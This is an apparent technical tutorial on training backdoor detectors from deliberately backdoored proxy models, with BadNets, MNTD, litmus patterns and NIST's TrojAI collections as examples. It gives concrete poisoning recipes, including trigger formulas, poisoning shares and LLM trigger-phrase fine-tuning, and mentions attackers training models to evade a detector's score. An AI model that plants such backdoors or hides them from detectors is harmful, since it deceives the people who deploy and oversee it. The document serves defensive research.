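# Training Backdoor Detectors on Deliberately Backdoored Proxy Models: How It Is Done and Whether It Transfers to Real Attacks

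## Why defenders train backdoored models of their own, and what they assume

A backdoor, or Trojan, is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a pattern, phrase or transformation the attacker chose in advance. On all other inputs the model works as its users expect. Many organisations download trained models from public repositories or pay others to train them, so they run models whose history they cannot inspect. One way to screen such a model is to train a classifier, the detector, to tell backdoored models from clean ones. Defenders have almost no real examples to train it on, so they make their own by training many clean models and many deliberately backdoored ones. These examples are called proxy models or shadow models, and the model being screened is called the target model. The method is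 useful only if a detector trained on proxies also catches backdoors planted by real attackers.

### A stop sign with a sticker

The standard example comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). The researchers trained a network to find US traffic signs in photographs and classify them as stop signs, speed-limit signs or warning signs. They added copies of stop-sign pictures to the training data, with a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note pasted onto the bottom of each sign, and labelled these copies as speed-limit signs. The network's average accuracy on ordinary photographs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without these copies, but it classified 90.3% of the stop signs with a yellow square as speed-limit signs. The researchers then photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit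 sign with 95% confidence.

A buyer's usual check would not have caught this backdoor. The buyer tests the model on held-out labelled examples and accepts it if its accuracy is above an agreed threshold. Those examples contain no yellow squares, because the buyer doesn't know they matter, so the backdoor never activates during the test. The small loss of accuracy is little help either, because the buyer has no backdoor-free version of the model to compare against. Another of Gu and colleagues' backdoored networks, triggered by a picture of a flower, even scored 90.2% on clean photographs, slightly above the network without a backdoor.

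Testing a model with stickers would require guessing which sticker triggers the backdoor. According to IARPA's *TrojAI*, the web page of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, an effective trigger has to be rare in normal use, or it would harm the model's ordinary performance and make users suspicious. But the trigger need not be artificial. In the page's example, a classifier distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their clothing, and an attacker has trained it to classify anyone with a military patch as a civilian.

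### Checking the model itself

A defender can look for backdoors in the training dataset, in each input as it arrives, or in the finished model. In *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019) argue for inspecting the model. Inspecting the dataset requires access to it and misses attacks that alter the model's weights directly, while inspecting inputs adds work every time someone uses the model. The model itself can be checked once, before deployment. From here on, we consider only this kind of check. However, *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) points out that without the training set, the only trace of a backdoor is its imprint on the trained weights.

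Defenders also cannot collect real backdoored models to train on. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the TrojAI programme's final report, that "hidden triggers are not currently being seen in the wild". Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, described a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. The scan found five malicious models. In the main campaign, attackers had hidden remote-control malware at the end of the model file and tampered with the chat template, the text that software wraps around each prompt. This was a real attack, but the harm came from the added malware and the altered template, so a detector cannot learn from it what a backdoor does to a network's weights. Since attackers design backdoors to escape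 notice, the lack of sightings is only weak evidence that none exist. It does mean that nobody has a labelled collection of real ones, whereas defenders can train as many proxies as their budget allows (TrojAI's test teams produced 19,264 models, about half of them backdoored).

### The method in general form

Write $f_1, \dots, f_m$ for the proxies and give each a label $b_i$, which is 1 if the defender backdoored it and 0 if it is clean. A function $\mathcal{F}$ turns each model into a list of numbers, its features. The pairs $(\mathcal{F}(f_i), b_i)$ then form an ordinary labelled dataset with one row per model, and the defender fits a classifier $g$ to it by choosing the parameters $\theta$ that minimise

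$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} L\big(g(\mathcal{F}(f_i);\theta),\, b_i\big),$$

where $L$ is a loss that grows as the score moves away from the correct label. To check a target model the defender computes $g(\mathcal{F}(f_{\text{target}});\theta)$ and treats a high score as grounds for suspicion. A spam filter learns from labelled emails in the same way. Here each training example is an entire neural network, and because the detector is a classifier of classifiers, many papers call it a meta-classifier.

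The defender's access to the target determines what $\mathcal{F}$ can be. With black-box access, the defender can send inputs and read outputs, usually a probability for each class, as with a model behind a cloud service. The features are the model's outputs on a fixed list of inputs, called the query set. Ten queries to a ten-class classifier yield 100 numbers. With white-box access, the defender has the architecture and the weights, as with a downloaded file, and can also use features such as the mean, the largest value or the singular values of each layer's weights. These limits apply only to the target. The defender trained the proxies and has full access to them. Xu and colleagues use this access to tune their queries with gradients computed through the proxies, even though their detector uses only the target's outputs.

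Defenders who can train thousands of proxy models may still need to download an untrusted model because, as Xu and colleagues argue, the proxies can be much worse than the target. They gave their simulated defender 2% of the training data and their attacker 50%. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the clean proxies reached 39% accuracy, which is too low to deploy, and the clean target models reached 61%. The method only needs a backdoor to have similar effects on poor models and good ones.

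### Older uses of the same idea

The procedure began as a way to attack privacy and trade secrets. In *Hacking Smart Machines with Smarter Ones* (2013), Ateniese, Felici and colleagues wanted to infer properties of the private data used to train a competitor's classifier, such as whether most of the voices in a speech recogniser's training data had a certain accent. They assembled datasets with and without the property, trained a classifier on each, encoded every classifier as feature vectors, and trained a decision tree on those vectors to predict the property. They assumed that the attacker knew the learning algorithm and had complete access to the target classifier. *Manipulating Transfer Learning for Property Inference* (2023) credits them with introducing this kind of attack, now called property inference.

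The term "shadow models" comes from *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016), by Shokri, Stronati and colleagues. They wanted to determine whether a particular record, such as a patient's hospital discharge, was in a model's training set, with only black-box access to the model. So they trained shadow models to imitate the target, using their own data. Because they knew which records each shadow model had and had not been trained on, they could train an attack model to tell the two groups apart from the shadow models' outputs. The shadow models had to resemble the target in both data and training method. *ML-Leaks* (2018) specified that this meant data from the same distribution, the same algorithm and the same hyperparameters, then tried to relax these requirements.

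*Property Inference Attacks on Fully Connected Neural Networks using Permutation Invariant Representations* (Ganju, Wang and colleagues, 2018) extended property inference to neural networks. Three of its five authors also worked with Xu on the backdoor detector published a year later, which made whether a model contains a backdoor one more yes-or-no property to infer. But someone who plants a backdoor wants it to stay hidden, whereas the owner of the speech recogniser had not arranged its training to mislead a snooper, and this difference matters for everything below.

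### Measuring the attack and the detector

A backdoored model's attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which it does what the attacker wants. If 200 stop signs carry the sticker and the model classifies 180 of them as speed-limit signs, the rate is 90%. Defenders need this figure for their own proxies too, because a proxy that failed to learn its backdoor behaves like a clean model, and labeling it "backdoored" gives the detector a mislabeled training example.

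A detector's AUC is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting half. Suppose three backdoored models score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The backdoored model scores higher in eight of the nine pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Perfect ranking gives an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

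AUC depends only on how a detector ranks models, so it does not penalise scores that are poor as probabilities. Reese and colleagues say that TrojAI adopted it for this reason. Under the programme's earlier measure, cross-entropy, one confident mistake worsened a team's result so much that teams spent their time adjusting and clipping their scores. But AUC does not determine the threshold for rejecting a model. In the example, a threshold of 0.65 flags no clean model but misses one backdoored model, while a threshold of 0.35 catches all three backdoored models but wrongly flags one clean model. The AUC is the same at both thresholds, and would be the same if backdoors were a thousand times rarer.

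### Five assumptions

To carry a verdict over from proxies to a stranger's model, the defender has to assume five things.

1. The attacks in the proxies resemble the real attack. The defender must settle the size, shape and position of the triggers, how faintly they blend into the input, which wrong answer they produce and how much of the training data carries them, all without knowing what the attacker chose. Xu and colleagues spread their bets by drawing these settings at random from a broad distribution, which they call jumbo learning, but they acknowledge that their distribution does not include every kind of backdoor.

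2. The defender has data similar to the target's. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ARCGEN*, state the usual version: the defender cannot see the actual training data but knows its overall distribution. That is easy to grant for traffic signs. It is harder when the vendor will not disclose what the model learned from.

3. The defender knows the target's architecture, meaning the type and arrangement of its layers, or else the architecture makes no difference to the features. Someone with the weights can read the architecture off the file and train proxies to match. Someone with black-box access often cannot, as Yang and colleagues note, and must hope that features learned on some architectures keep their meaning on others.

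4. Clean and backdoored proxies differ only in the backdoor. A classifier will use any difference that separates its two groups, including accidental ones. Reese and colleagues name overall accuracy and the rate of misclassification as serious confounders, since a badly trained network that keeps mistaking one class for another can look much like a backdoored one. The recipe for the proxies can introduce differences as well. Xu and colleagues, for instance, add the poisoned examples to the clean dataset instead of replacing clean ones, so their backdoored proxies train on 5% to 50% more examples than their clean proxies do.

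5. The attacker has not adapted to the detector. An attacker who holds a copy can include its score among the quantities that training minimises, and so look for a model that keeps its backdoor and still appears clean.

The easiest way to evaluate a detector is to train it on some of the proxies and compute the AUC on the rest. A high AUC means that the features carry usable information and that the classifier has done more than memorise individual models. But the same procedure made both sets, so the held-out AUC estimates performance on $P$, the distribution of models which that procedure generates. It does not estimate performance on $Q$, the distribution of models that the defender will meet in practice. The assumptions about attacks, data and architecture all concern how far $Q$ departs from $P$, and drawing more models from $P$ cannot show this. If the procedure only puts square stickers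 on traffic signs and trains one type of network, the held-out proxies will also be networks of that type, and any backdoors in them will also be triggered by square stickers.

The held-out score also does not measure how well the detector works against an adaptive attacker, who trains a model in response to the detector, because none of the held-out proxies were trained that way.

The two groups of proxies must also differ only in the backdoor, and the defender can check this because they made both groups. One simple check is whether clean accuracy alone predicts which held-out proxies have backdoors. The AUC won't reveal an accidental difference between the groups, because the held-out proxies share that difference and it raises the AUC. For example, the backdoored proxies might have had larger training sets. A detector that learned to recognise only the effects of the extra data could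 rank held-out proxies almost perfectly, but it would do no better than chance against an attacker who kept the dataset the same size by replacing clean examples with poisoned ones.

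## Choosing and training the proxy models

The clean half of a proxy collection is simple to make. Xu and colleagues trained the same network on the same clean data 2,048 times, changing only the random starting weights. To make the backdoored half, researchers must also decide which attacks to include.

A defender could avoid that decision by training a detector on clean models alone and flagging anything unusual. When Xu and colleagues tried this on backdoors triggered by a small patch, the AUC was 0.62 on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and 0.64 on CIFAR-10. With backdoored proxies in the training set, it rose to 0.998 and 0.92. On household and business electricity records with faint triggers, the clean-only detector did just as well as the one trained with backdoored proxies, but on some tasks it did worse than chance. Xu and colleagues left the reason for future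 work.

### Drawing attacks at random

In jumbo learning, the defender draws a new attack at random for every backdoored proxy. Each attack turns a clean input $x$ into a triggered input $x'$ with a new label $y'$:

$$x' = (1-m)\,x + m\,\big((1-\alpha)\,t + \alpha x\big), \qquad y' = y_t.$$

For an image, the multiplication is done pixel by pixel. The mask $m$ is 1 at the pixels the trigger covers and 0 elsewhere, so it determines the trigger's shape, size and position. The pattern $t$ holds the trigger's pixel values. The transparency $\alpha$ sets how much of the original image shows through the trigger. At $\alpha = 0$ the trigger fully replaces the pixels under it, and at $\alpha = 0.95$ the blend is 5% trigger and 95% original image. The target label $y_t$ is the wrong label the attacker wants the model to output. The poisoning share $p$ is the number of triggered copies in the training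 data divided by the size of the clean dataset.

For example, a 28-by-28-pixel MNIST image of a 7 has values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). If the draw gives a 3-by-3 square at the foot of the digit, $\alpha = 0.6$, target label 2 and $p = 10\%$, the mask is 1 at nine pixels and 0 at the other 775, which stay unchanged. One of the nine is on the black background and has a pattern value of 0.8, so its new value is $0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0 = 0.32$, a dim grey. Another is on the white stroke and has a pattern value of 0.3, so its new value is $0.4 \times 0.3 + 0.6 \times 1 = 0.72$.

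The defender in this example has 1,200 clean images, which is 2% of MNIST's training set. The defender picks 120 of them at random, makes a triggered copy of each, labels every copy "2" and adds the copies to the 1,200 originals. A network trained on these 1,320 images is one backdoored proxy. Only about 108 of the copies have a wrong label, because the random selection doesn't exclude the target class and about 12 of the copies already show a 2. For the next proxy, the defender draws all the settings again.

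For images, Xu and colleagues used a trigger that covered the whole image in a fifth of the draws, with $\alpha$ between 0.8 and 0.95. In the rest, the trigger was a square of between 2×2 and 5×5 pixels at a random position. A quarter of the squares were opaque, and the others had $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 0.8. They drew the value of each pattern pixel uniformly between 0 and 1, the target class uniformly from all classes, and $p$ uniformly between 5% and 50%.

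The simulated attacker drew from narrower ranges and used only opaque squares and whole-image blends. So about 20% of the backdoored proxies contain the attacker's kind of square, 20% contain the attacker's kind of blend, and 60% contain a partly transparent square that no target in the main test used. Both attacks in that test therefore count as seen.

The formula also applies to other kinds of data. In one-second voice commands, the mask selects a stretch of 0.05 to 0.2 seconds, and in electricity records it selects one to five consecutive hours. Words can't be blended, so in film reviews the attack inserts a random phrase of one or two words. But because the formula always produces a single target label and changes each pixel in place, it cannot describe a backdoor whose wrong answer depends on the input's true class, or a trigger that warps the image. Xu and colleagues suggest that a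 defender who learns of a new kind of attack should add it to the distribution.

### How much data, how many proxies, and what they cost

The defender also has to decide how good the proxies need to be. Two collections trained on CIFAR-10 are near opposite ends of the quality range.

| CIFAR-10 collection | Xu and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Defender's share of the training set | 2% | 45% |
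| Attacker's share | 50% | 55% |
| Proxies | 2,048 clean, 2,048 backdoored | 256 clean and 256 backdoored for each of three architectures |
| Accuracy of clean proxies | 39.3% | 89.4% |
| Accuracy of clean targets | 61.3% | 89.6% |
| Accuracy of backdoored proxies | not reported | 87.0% |
| Attack success rate of backdoored proxies | not reported | 92.5% |

Two per cent of CIFAR-10's training set is 1,000 photographs, or about 100 per class, which probably accounts for most of the gap between 39% and 61%. Yang and colleagues chose a much larger share because they argue that too little data can make a model's behaviour uncertain and its features harder to analyse. Their concern is reasonable, since the outputs of a network that misclassifies most ordinary photographs depend heavily on accidents of training, which can hide the effect of a backdoor. However, detectors trained on Xu and colleagues'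 poor proxies still reached an AUC of 0.92 for patches and 0.95 for blends. The two collections also differ in their architectures and numbers of proxies, so comparing their results doesn't isolate the effect of data.

With the larger share of data, Yang and colleagues' clean proxies were almost exactly as accurate as the clean targets, so a defender could deploy one of the proxies instead of a stranger's model. Their setting therefore suits a model marketplace that screens other people's uploads better than it suits a customer who is short of data. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, some of the accuracy gap returned, with the clean proxies reaching 73.4% and the clean targets 84.2%.

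Xu and colleagues varied the number of proxies on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with patch triggers. They obtained good detection with only 128 clean and 128 backdoored proxies, and the AUC kept rising as they added more, reaching 0.998 on MNIST and 0.92 on CIFAR-10 with the full collection. A collection can contain far fewer distinct attacks than backdoored models. Yang and colleagues' 768 backdoored CIFAR-10 proxies represent 256 different attacks, each used on three architectures, because their method compares models that have the same backdoor but different architectures.

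Xu and colleagues' MNIST proxies took about 12 seconds each on one consumer graphics card, and training the detector, including the tuning of its queries, took another 125 seconds. The total is

$$4{,}096 \times 12 + 125 = 49{,}277 \text{ seconds},$$

or about 14 hours, without counting a further set of proxies for validation. After that, checking a target takes under three milliseconds. Neural Cleanse, a trigger-inversion method that needs no proxies, took 57 seconds per target on the same task, so on time alone the full collection pays for itself after about 860 targets. With 256 proxies the preparation takes less than an hour, and the break-even point falls to about 56 targets.

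These figures depend on the models being tiny. If each proxy took ten minutes to train, 4,096 of them would take 28 days on one card. Each new task also needs its own collection of proxies, because a detector trained on digit classifiers does not work on voice-command classifiers.

### How NIST made the TrojAI models

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) built collections of models for the TrojAI programme, some as training examples for the competing teams and others as hidden tests. The first round, *image-classification-jun2020*, has 1,000 training models, half of them backdoored. Each model classifies five kinds of invented traffic sign, which NIST pasted onto photographs of roads with varying weather, viewing angle and zoom. The trigger is a polygon of one colour with 3 to 12 sides, placed on the sign. It covers roughly 6% or 20% of the sign, and NIST poisoned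 roughly 10% or 50% of the images in the target class. Xu and colleagues calculate their poisoning share from the whole dataset, so their percentages aren't comparable with NIST's. NIST plotted detection error against trigger size, poisoning share and architecture, and found no strong relation with any of them.

For the second round, NIST's *image-classification-aug2020*, the team added Instagram-style colour filters, which alter the whole image, so a search for a compact patch cannot find them. It also varied the number of classes from 5 to 25, let the trigger affect one class, two classes or all of them, and used more than twenty architectures.

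A network can learn a polygon trigger by simply treating the polygon as a mark of the target class. Reese and colleagues report that the test team prevented this by also pasting triggers onto signs that the backdoor was not supposed to affect and keeping their correct labels, so the network had to learn the combination of trigger and source class. In other models, the trigger worked only in one position or only in one colour. Some models contained as many as four triggers.

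Language models needed a different approach. The team first fine-tuned them to give a fixed response to a fixed trigger phrase, such as "mercury laboratory thermometer". The models saw the phrase so often that they completed it whenever they were given the word "mercury", which made the backdoor very easy to find. The team then kept the fixed trigger phrases but used a Llama model to write altered answers that varied with the question, such as a correct reply that drifts into an advertisement for an invented product. Anyone making such proxies can check whether a model has memorized its trigger by giving it the first word and comparing the probability it assigns to the remaining words with the probability a clean model assigns to them.

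Agents that learn by trial and error have no fixed dataset to poison, so the team changed the agents' rewards. In one environment, an agent crossed a grid and normally earned a reward for reaching the goal. When the trigger was present, it earned the reward for stepping into lava. Reese and colleagues report that the best mix of normal and triggered episodes for training varied with the environment and the trigger.

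NIST trained 28,235 models that it did not release, more than the 19,264 in the released and test collections together. According to NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2025), a catalogue entry for the unreleased models, some were spare and others failed the release criteria for accuracy or attack success rate. The total combines both groups, so the number that failed is unclear. The image classifiers in the first two rounds all exceed 99% accuracy on clean images. AFCEA, a US association for military communications, reports Reese's estimate that some of the models that passed had attack success rates of 90–95%.

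The test team trained models from scratch where it could, so each started from different random weights and ended with very different ones. Fine-tuning, which continues the training of an existing model, changes the weights only slightly, and a detector with access to the original model can subtract its weights and inspect the difference. Reese and colleagues say that this made detection significantly easier for methods that analyze weights. But training large language models from scratch was too expensive, so every language-model round used fine-tuning. For one of these rounds, NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* lists Llama 2 models made with ordinary fine-tuning and with LoRA, which trains a small set of low-rank weight changes.

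### Backdoors that did not take

Putting triggered examples into the training data does not guarantee that the network learns the backdoor. For *Odyssey*, Edraki, Karim and colleagues (2020) built a collection of 3,460 clean and backdoored image classifiers and measured how the share of poisoned training images affected the result. Below about 10%, there were too few triggered images and the attack succeeded less often. At 50%, the networks became poor at classifying clean images, so the researchers settled on 15–20%. The effect of trigger size depended on the attack. A larger trigger helped when every class mapped to one target label, but it hurt when each class had its own wrong label, because the trigger then hid more of the object the network had to recognise.

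Xu and colleagues' range of 5–50% extends well beyond 15–20% on both sides. Their weakest possible draw on CIFAR-10 would be 50 triggered photographs with a pattern that contributes 5% of each pixel. A small network that reaches only 39% accuracy might easily fail to learn it. They don't report attack success rates for the backdoored proxies, only for the targets, where the average was between 90% and nearly 100% for each attack and task. The high AUC on those targets suggests that enough of the proxies' backdoors worked, but an unknown number of proxies may have been mislabelled as backdoored. A trigger that shifts every class to the next one had low success on voice commands and film reviews, so Xu and colleagues left those cases out.

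Failed backdoors in a test set lower the AUC that even a perfect detector can expect. If a fraction $f$ of the models labelled "backdoored" are really clean, a perfect detector scores them like any other clean model. Each then outscores a clean model only half the time, so the best expected AUC is $1 - f/2$. This happened in the first TrojAI round, when a software bug left some "poisoned" models with no trigger. NIST lists four such models in the training set and two in the test set, although its notice to participants counted four altogether. If half of the 100 test models were labelled "poisoned", two mislabelled ones would have limited a perfect detector to an AUC of about 0.98.

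Supposedly clean models can also contain a trigger. According to the US Department of Commerce's data catalogue, this happened to some models in a later round of text classifiers while the dataset was being packaged.

Measuring the attack success rate of every finished model, after packaging, checks for both errors. The triggered inputs should come from classes other than the target class, since a correct answer of "2" on a picture of a 2 is not evidence of a backdoor. Clean proxies need the same test to provide a baseline. A poor ten-class classifier may give the target label to a tenth of all images by chance, and a large patch can confuse a network that has no backdoor.

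A defender who discards weak backdoors should record which ones. If the failures are mostly faint triggers, discarding them narrows the collection to conspicuous attacks, while a real attacker may accept a trigger that works half the time. NIST's *mitigation-llm-instruct-oct2024*, a set of backdoored Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 models, has intended attack success rates of 50%, 80% and 95%, each with a tolerance of ten percentage points. Proxies made this way cover weaker attacks and still have reliable labels.

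### When the detector learns the recipe

Because Xu and colleagues' backdoored proxies have extra training examples, they may also differ from the clean proxies in how many weight updates they receive. If both groups make the same number of passes over their data, a proxy with $p = 50\%$ receives 50% more updates than a clean one. The same is true of the backdoored targets in the main test, so a good result there can't rule out that the detector was responding to the extra updates. The detector also did well on backdoors planted by retraining a finished model without changing its original training set, but that attack also gives the backdoored models training that the clean ones never had.

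A sham attack would distinguish between the two explanations. The defender adds as many triggered copies to a clean proxy's dataset as a backdoored proxy gets, but keeps their correct labels. The sham model is then trained on the same images for the same number of updates, but without any wrong labels. If a detector that never trained on sham models gives them higher scores than ordinary clean proxies, it has learned something about the recipe. Adding sham models to the clean half of the detector's training set is the remedy.

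Other differences call for their own controls:

- **Random seed.** A script may start every clean proxy from the same initial weights and every backdoored proxy from new ones. Features taken from the weights can then reveal which group a model belongs to. Training one clean and one backdoored proxy from each seed removes the clue, as long as both go on the same side of the split between training and test data.
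- **Training data.** If the clean proxies use one sample of images and the backdoored proxies another, the detector can learn to tell the samples apart. Each pair should share its clean images and any processing of them. Edraki and colleagues, for example, added background noise to images to stop backdoors activating by accident, and anyone who copies that step should apply it to both groups.
- **Training length.** It is tempting to keep training a backdoored proxy until its backdoor works. The clean partner should then get the same number of updates, with the same learning-rate schedule.
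- **Starting checkpoint.** If the clean examples are public models as downloaded and the backdoored examples are fine-tuned versions of them, the detector can succeed by recognising fine-tuning. It would then flag every harmless model that somebody had adapted to a new task. The control is to fine-tune clean models from the same checkpoint, with the same settings and the same number of steps, on data without a backdoor.

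Backdoored and clean proxies can differ in accuracy even when their training recipes match. Yang and colleagues' backdoored CIFAR-10 proxies were on average 2.4 percentage points less accurate than their clean ones. Edraki and colleagues rejected backdoored models whose accuracy was not close to a clean model's, and the difference they gave as an example, 2%, is smaller than that average gap. Part of the gap may be a real effect of the backdoor, but a detector shouldn't rely on it, because an attacker can train more carefully and many clean models are mediocre. Partly for this reason, the TrojAI test team aimed for high accuracy in all its models. It also tried to make them resistant to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered after training to fool a network that has no backdoor.

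Training logs allow a broader check. For the second TrojAI round, NIST published each model's settings, final statistics and statistics for every pass over the data. A defender with such records can train a simple classifier to tell clean proxies from backdoored ones using accuracy, final loss and number of updates, but nothing that describes the attack. If the classifier does much better than chance on held-out proxies, the two groups need rebalancing, for instance by selecting clean and backdoored proxies with matching accuracy.

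The most direct test uses only clean models. The defender makes one group with the procedure for clean proxies and another with the procedure for backdoored proxies but with correct labels, then trains the detector to tell the groups apart. Its AUC on held-out models should be close to 0.5. A clearly higher AUC measures how much the detector can learn about the training procedure from the features.

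### Near-copies in the training and test sets

Suppose a defender has 20 starting checkpoints and fine-tunes ten proxies from each, all ten clean or all ten backdoored. The defender then randomly assigns 80% of the 200 models to the training set and the rest to the test set. For a typical test model, the training set contains about seven models from the same checkpoint, with nearly the same weights and the same label. A detector that finds the most similar training model and copies its label would score almost perfectly but could not recognise a backdoor in a model from a new source.

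Training from scratch reduces this problem, and Edraki and colleagues required it for every model in their collection to avoid what they call dataset bias. Where fine-tuning is unavoidable, the defender should make both clean and backdoored proxies from every checkpoint, so that the detector can't infer the label by recognising the checkpoint. All models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint should also go on the same side of the split. Comparing the AUC under this split with the AUC under a random one gives an estimate of how much the detector relied on familiar models.

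Attacks can have near-copies too. If Yang and colleagues' proxies were split at random, the same trigger with the same target label would often appear in both sets, in networks of different architectures. Models that share an attack setting therefore have to stay in the same set. Xu and colleagues took a similar precaution by not letting any proxy use the exact attack setting of a target model. This excludes very little for images, because a patch of random pixel values almost never repeats exactly, and a nearly identical patch would still be allowed. It excludes more for film reviews, where a one-word trigger could well come up twice.

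The defender can usually find near-copies that the records don't show by comparing the models' weights. This means measuring the distance between every training model and every test model of the same architecture, and looking for pairs that are far closer than the rest. For LoRA adapters, including those in PADBench, the defender has to compare only the adapters' weight changes, since adapters for the same base model share all of its original weights.

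## Detectors that query the model

A defender with black-box access to the target has to build its features from its outputs. For a query set $X = \{x_1, \dots, x_k\}$ and models with $c$ classes, the features of model $f_i$ are

$$\mathcal{R}_i(X) = \big[\,f_i(x_1)\,\|\,\dots\,\|\,f_i(x_k)\,\big] \in \mathbb{R}^{ck},$$

where $\|$ means joining the lists end to end. Xu and colleagues used ten queries, which gave 100 numbers for a ten-class classifier and only ten for their electricity classifier, which has a single output. They named the resulting detector MNTD, for Meta Neural Trojan Detection.

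Outputs are easier to compare across models than weights are, because pixels and classes keep the same order in every model. *Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning* (Kahana, Horwitz and colleagues, 2024) points out that the neurons within a layer have no fixed order, so two networks can compute the same function with their weights shuffled.

How much a detector can learn from queries depends on what the target model returns. *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (Oh et al., 2017) used 100 queries to infer twelve properties of digit classifiers, such as the activation function and the size of the training set. Average accuracy was 73.4% with all the class probabilities, 69.7% with only the ranking of the classes, and 39.5% with only the top class, compared with 34.9% for guessing. None of the twelve properties was a backdoor, but a backdoor detector would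 probably also lose most of its information if a service returned only the top class.

### Tuning the queries

The simplest query set is random noise. Its weakness is that backdoored and clean models behave alike on most inputs, so most random queries tell the detector little. Xu and colleagues therefore optimise the queries together with the classifier:

$$\min_{X,\,\theta}\; \sum_{i=1}^{m} L\big(\mathrm{META}(\mathcal{R}_i(X);\theta),\, b_i\big).$$

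Here META is a two-layer neural network with parameters $\theta$, $b_i$ is the proxy's label as before, and the loss $L$ is binary cross-entropy. If the detector assigns probability $q_i$ to a proxy being backdoored, the loss is $-\log q_i$ for a backdoored proxy and $-\log(1-q_i)$ for a clean one. A backdoored proxy with $q_i = 0.9$ adds 0.11 to the sum, and one with $q_i = 0.1$ adds 2.30.

The queries start as Gaussian noise. At each step the defender runs proxies on the current queries, computes the loss, and adjusts both $\theta$ and the pixels of the queries to reduce it. The gradient for query $x_j$ is

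$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} J_i(x_j)^{\top}\, \frac{\partial L_i}{\partial f_i(x_j)},$$

where $L_i$ is proxy $i$'s term in the loss and the matrix $J_i(x_j)$ holds the rate at which each output of proxy $i$ changes with each pixel. Suppose that brightening one pixel slightly raises the probability of "2" by 0.03 in a backdoored proxy and by 0.01 in a clean one, and that META treats a high "2" as suspicious. Brightening that pixel widens the gap between the two, so the update will tend to brighten it.

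Backpropagation computes $J_i$ from the proxy's weights, which the defender has and which stay fixed. After training, the queries are fixed too, so checking a target model takes ten ordinary predictions and no gradients.

Film reviews need a different procedure, because a word can't change by a small amount. Xu and colleagues tuned the embeddings, the lists of numbers that the network converts words into, and fed them directly to the target. This requires access to the target's embedding layer, so the film-review version is not fully black-box.

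Xu and colleagues took the idea of query tuning from Oh and colleagues, who raised their average accuracy on the twelve properties from 73.4% to 80.1% by tuning the queries. The benefit could be much larger for backdoors, where MNTD's AUC fell by up to 30 percentage points without tuning. The number of queries had little effect.

### Litmus patterns and one-pixel signatures

Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Litmus Patterns*, developed a detector very similar to MNTD. Litmus patterns are images tuned through the training models in the same way as MNTD queries. The detector passes the target's logits (the raw class scores before conversion to probabilities) to a single-layer classifier. Kolouri and colleagues penalised differences between neighbouring pixels to keep the patterns from becoming too noisy. They also switched off random parts of the training models during tuning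 so that the patterns would depend less on any particular network.

Each experiment used between 1,000 and 2,000 trained networks. Each backdoored network misclassified one source class as one target class when a small patch was present. The networks used to test the detector had a different set of ten patches from those used to train it. With ten litmus patterns, the AUC was 1.00 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, 0.90 and 0.96 on two architectures for German traffic signs, and 0.92 on Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class set of small photographs. With ten images of random noise and the same kind of classifier, the AUC was 0.86 on MNIST and between 0.54 and 0.59 on the rest. A single noise image gave a higher AUC on MNIST (0.94) than ten did, probably because the classifier overfit the extra outputs.

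That comparison is good evidence for tuning, since only the queries differed. But tuning doesn't help with every property of a model. Kahana and colleagues studied small networks that each encode one picture of a piece of clothing, and tried to predict the type of clothing from a network's outputs. Accuracy was 78.4% with 64 tuned queries and 83.2% with 64 random ones. They suspected overfitting, and when they produced the queries with a shared generator that limited the patterns available, accuracy rose to 86.1%. Tuning probably helps more with backdoors because an attacker tries to leave a model's behaviour unchanged on ordinary inputs, whereas the picture a network encodes affects its output for almost any query.

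Huang, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *One-Pixel Signature*, avoided tuning altogether. They start with a black image $I_0$, change one pixel at a time through all its possible values, and record the highest probability that each class reaches:

$$S_k(i,j) = \max_{v \in [0,1]} \; p\big(y = k \mid I_0 \text{ with pixel } (i,j) \text{ set to } v\big).$$

The result is one map per class, with a value for every pixel. A network trained to react to a small patch should also be unusually sensitive to single pixels. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the highest value in the average map was 0.07 for clean networks and 0.90 for backdoored ones, but on MNIST the difference was much smaller, with 0.27 for clean networks and 0.33 for backdoored ones.

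For most datasets, Huang and colleagues trained the detector on 300 clean networks and 300 backdoored ones whose triggers were random patches. They tested it on the same number of new networks, with small pictures of clothing as triggers. It classified 95.7% of the networks correctly on MNIST, 94.6% on Fashion-MNIST, 88.5% on German traffic signs and 88.7% on the ImageNet subset. For the ImageNet subset, they used 100 pairs of networks instead of 300. For MNIST, 25 pairs were enough to reach about 95%.

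The three detectors differ considerably in what they ask of a target, as the figures for an MNIST classifier show.

| | MNTD | Universal Litmus Patterns | One-pixel signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 10, tuned | up to 10, tuned | 200,704, fixed |
| What the detector records | class probabilities | logits | highest probability of each class at each pixel |
| Features | 100 | up to 100 | 7,840 |
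| Classifier | two-layer network | single layer | convolutional network |
| Gradients through the training models | yes | yes | no |

The 200,704 queries consist of one for each of 256 grey levels at each of 784 pixels. Running that many is practical for a small model on the defender's own computer, but expensive on a service that charges for each prediction.

### Why a query need not look like the trigger

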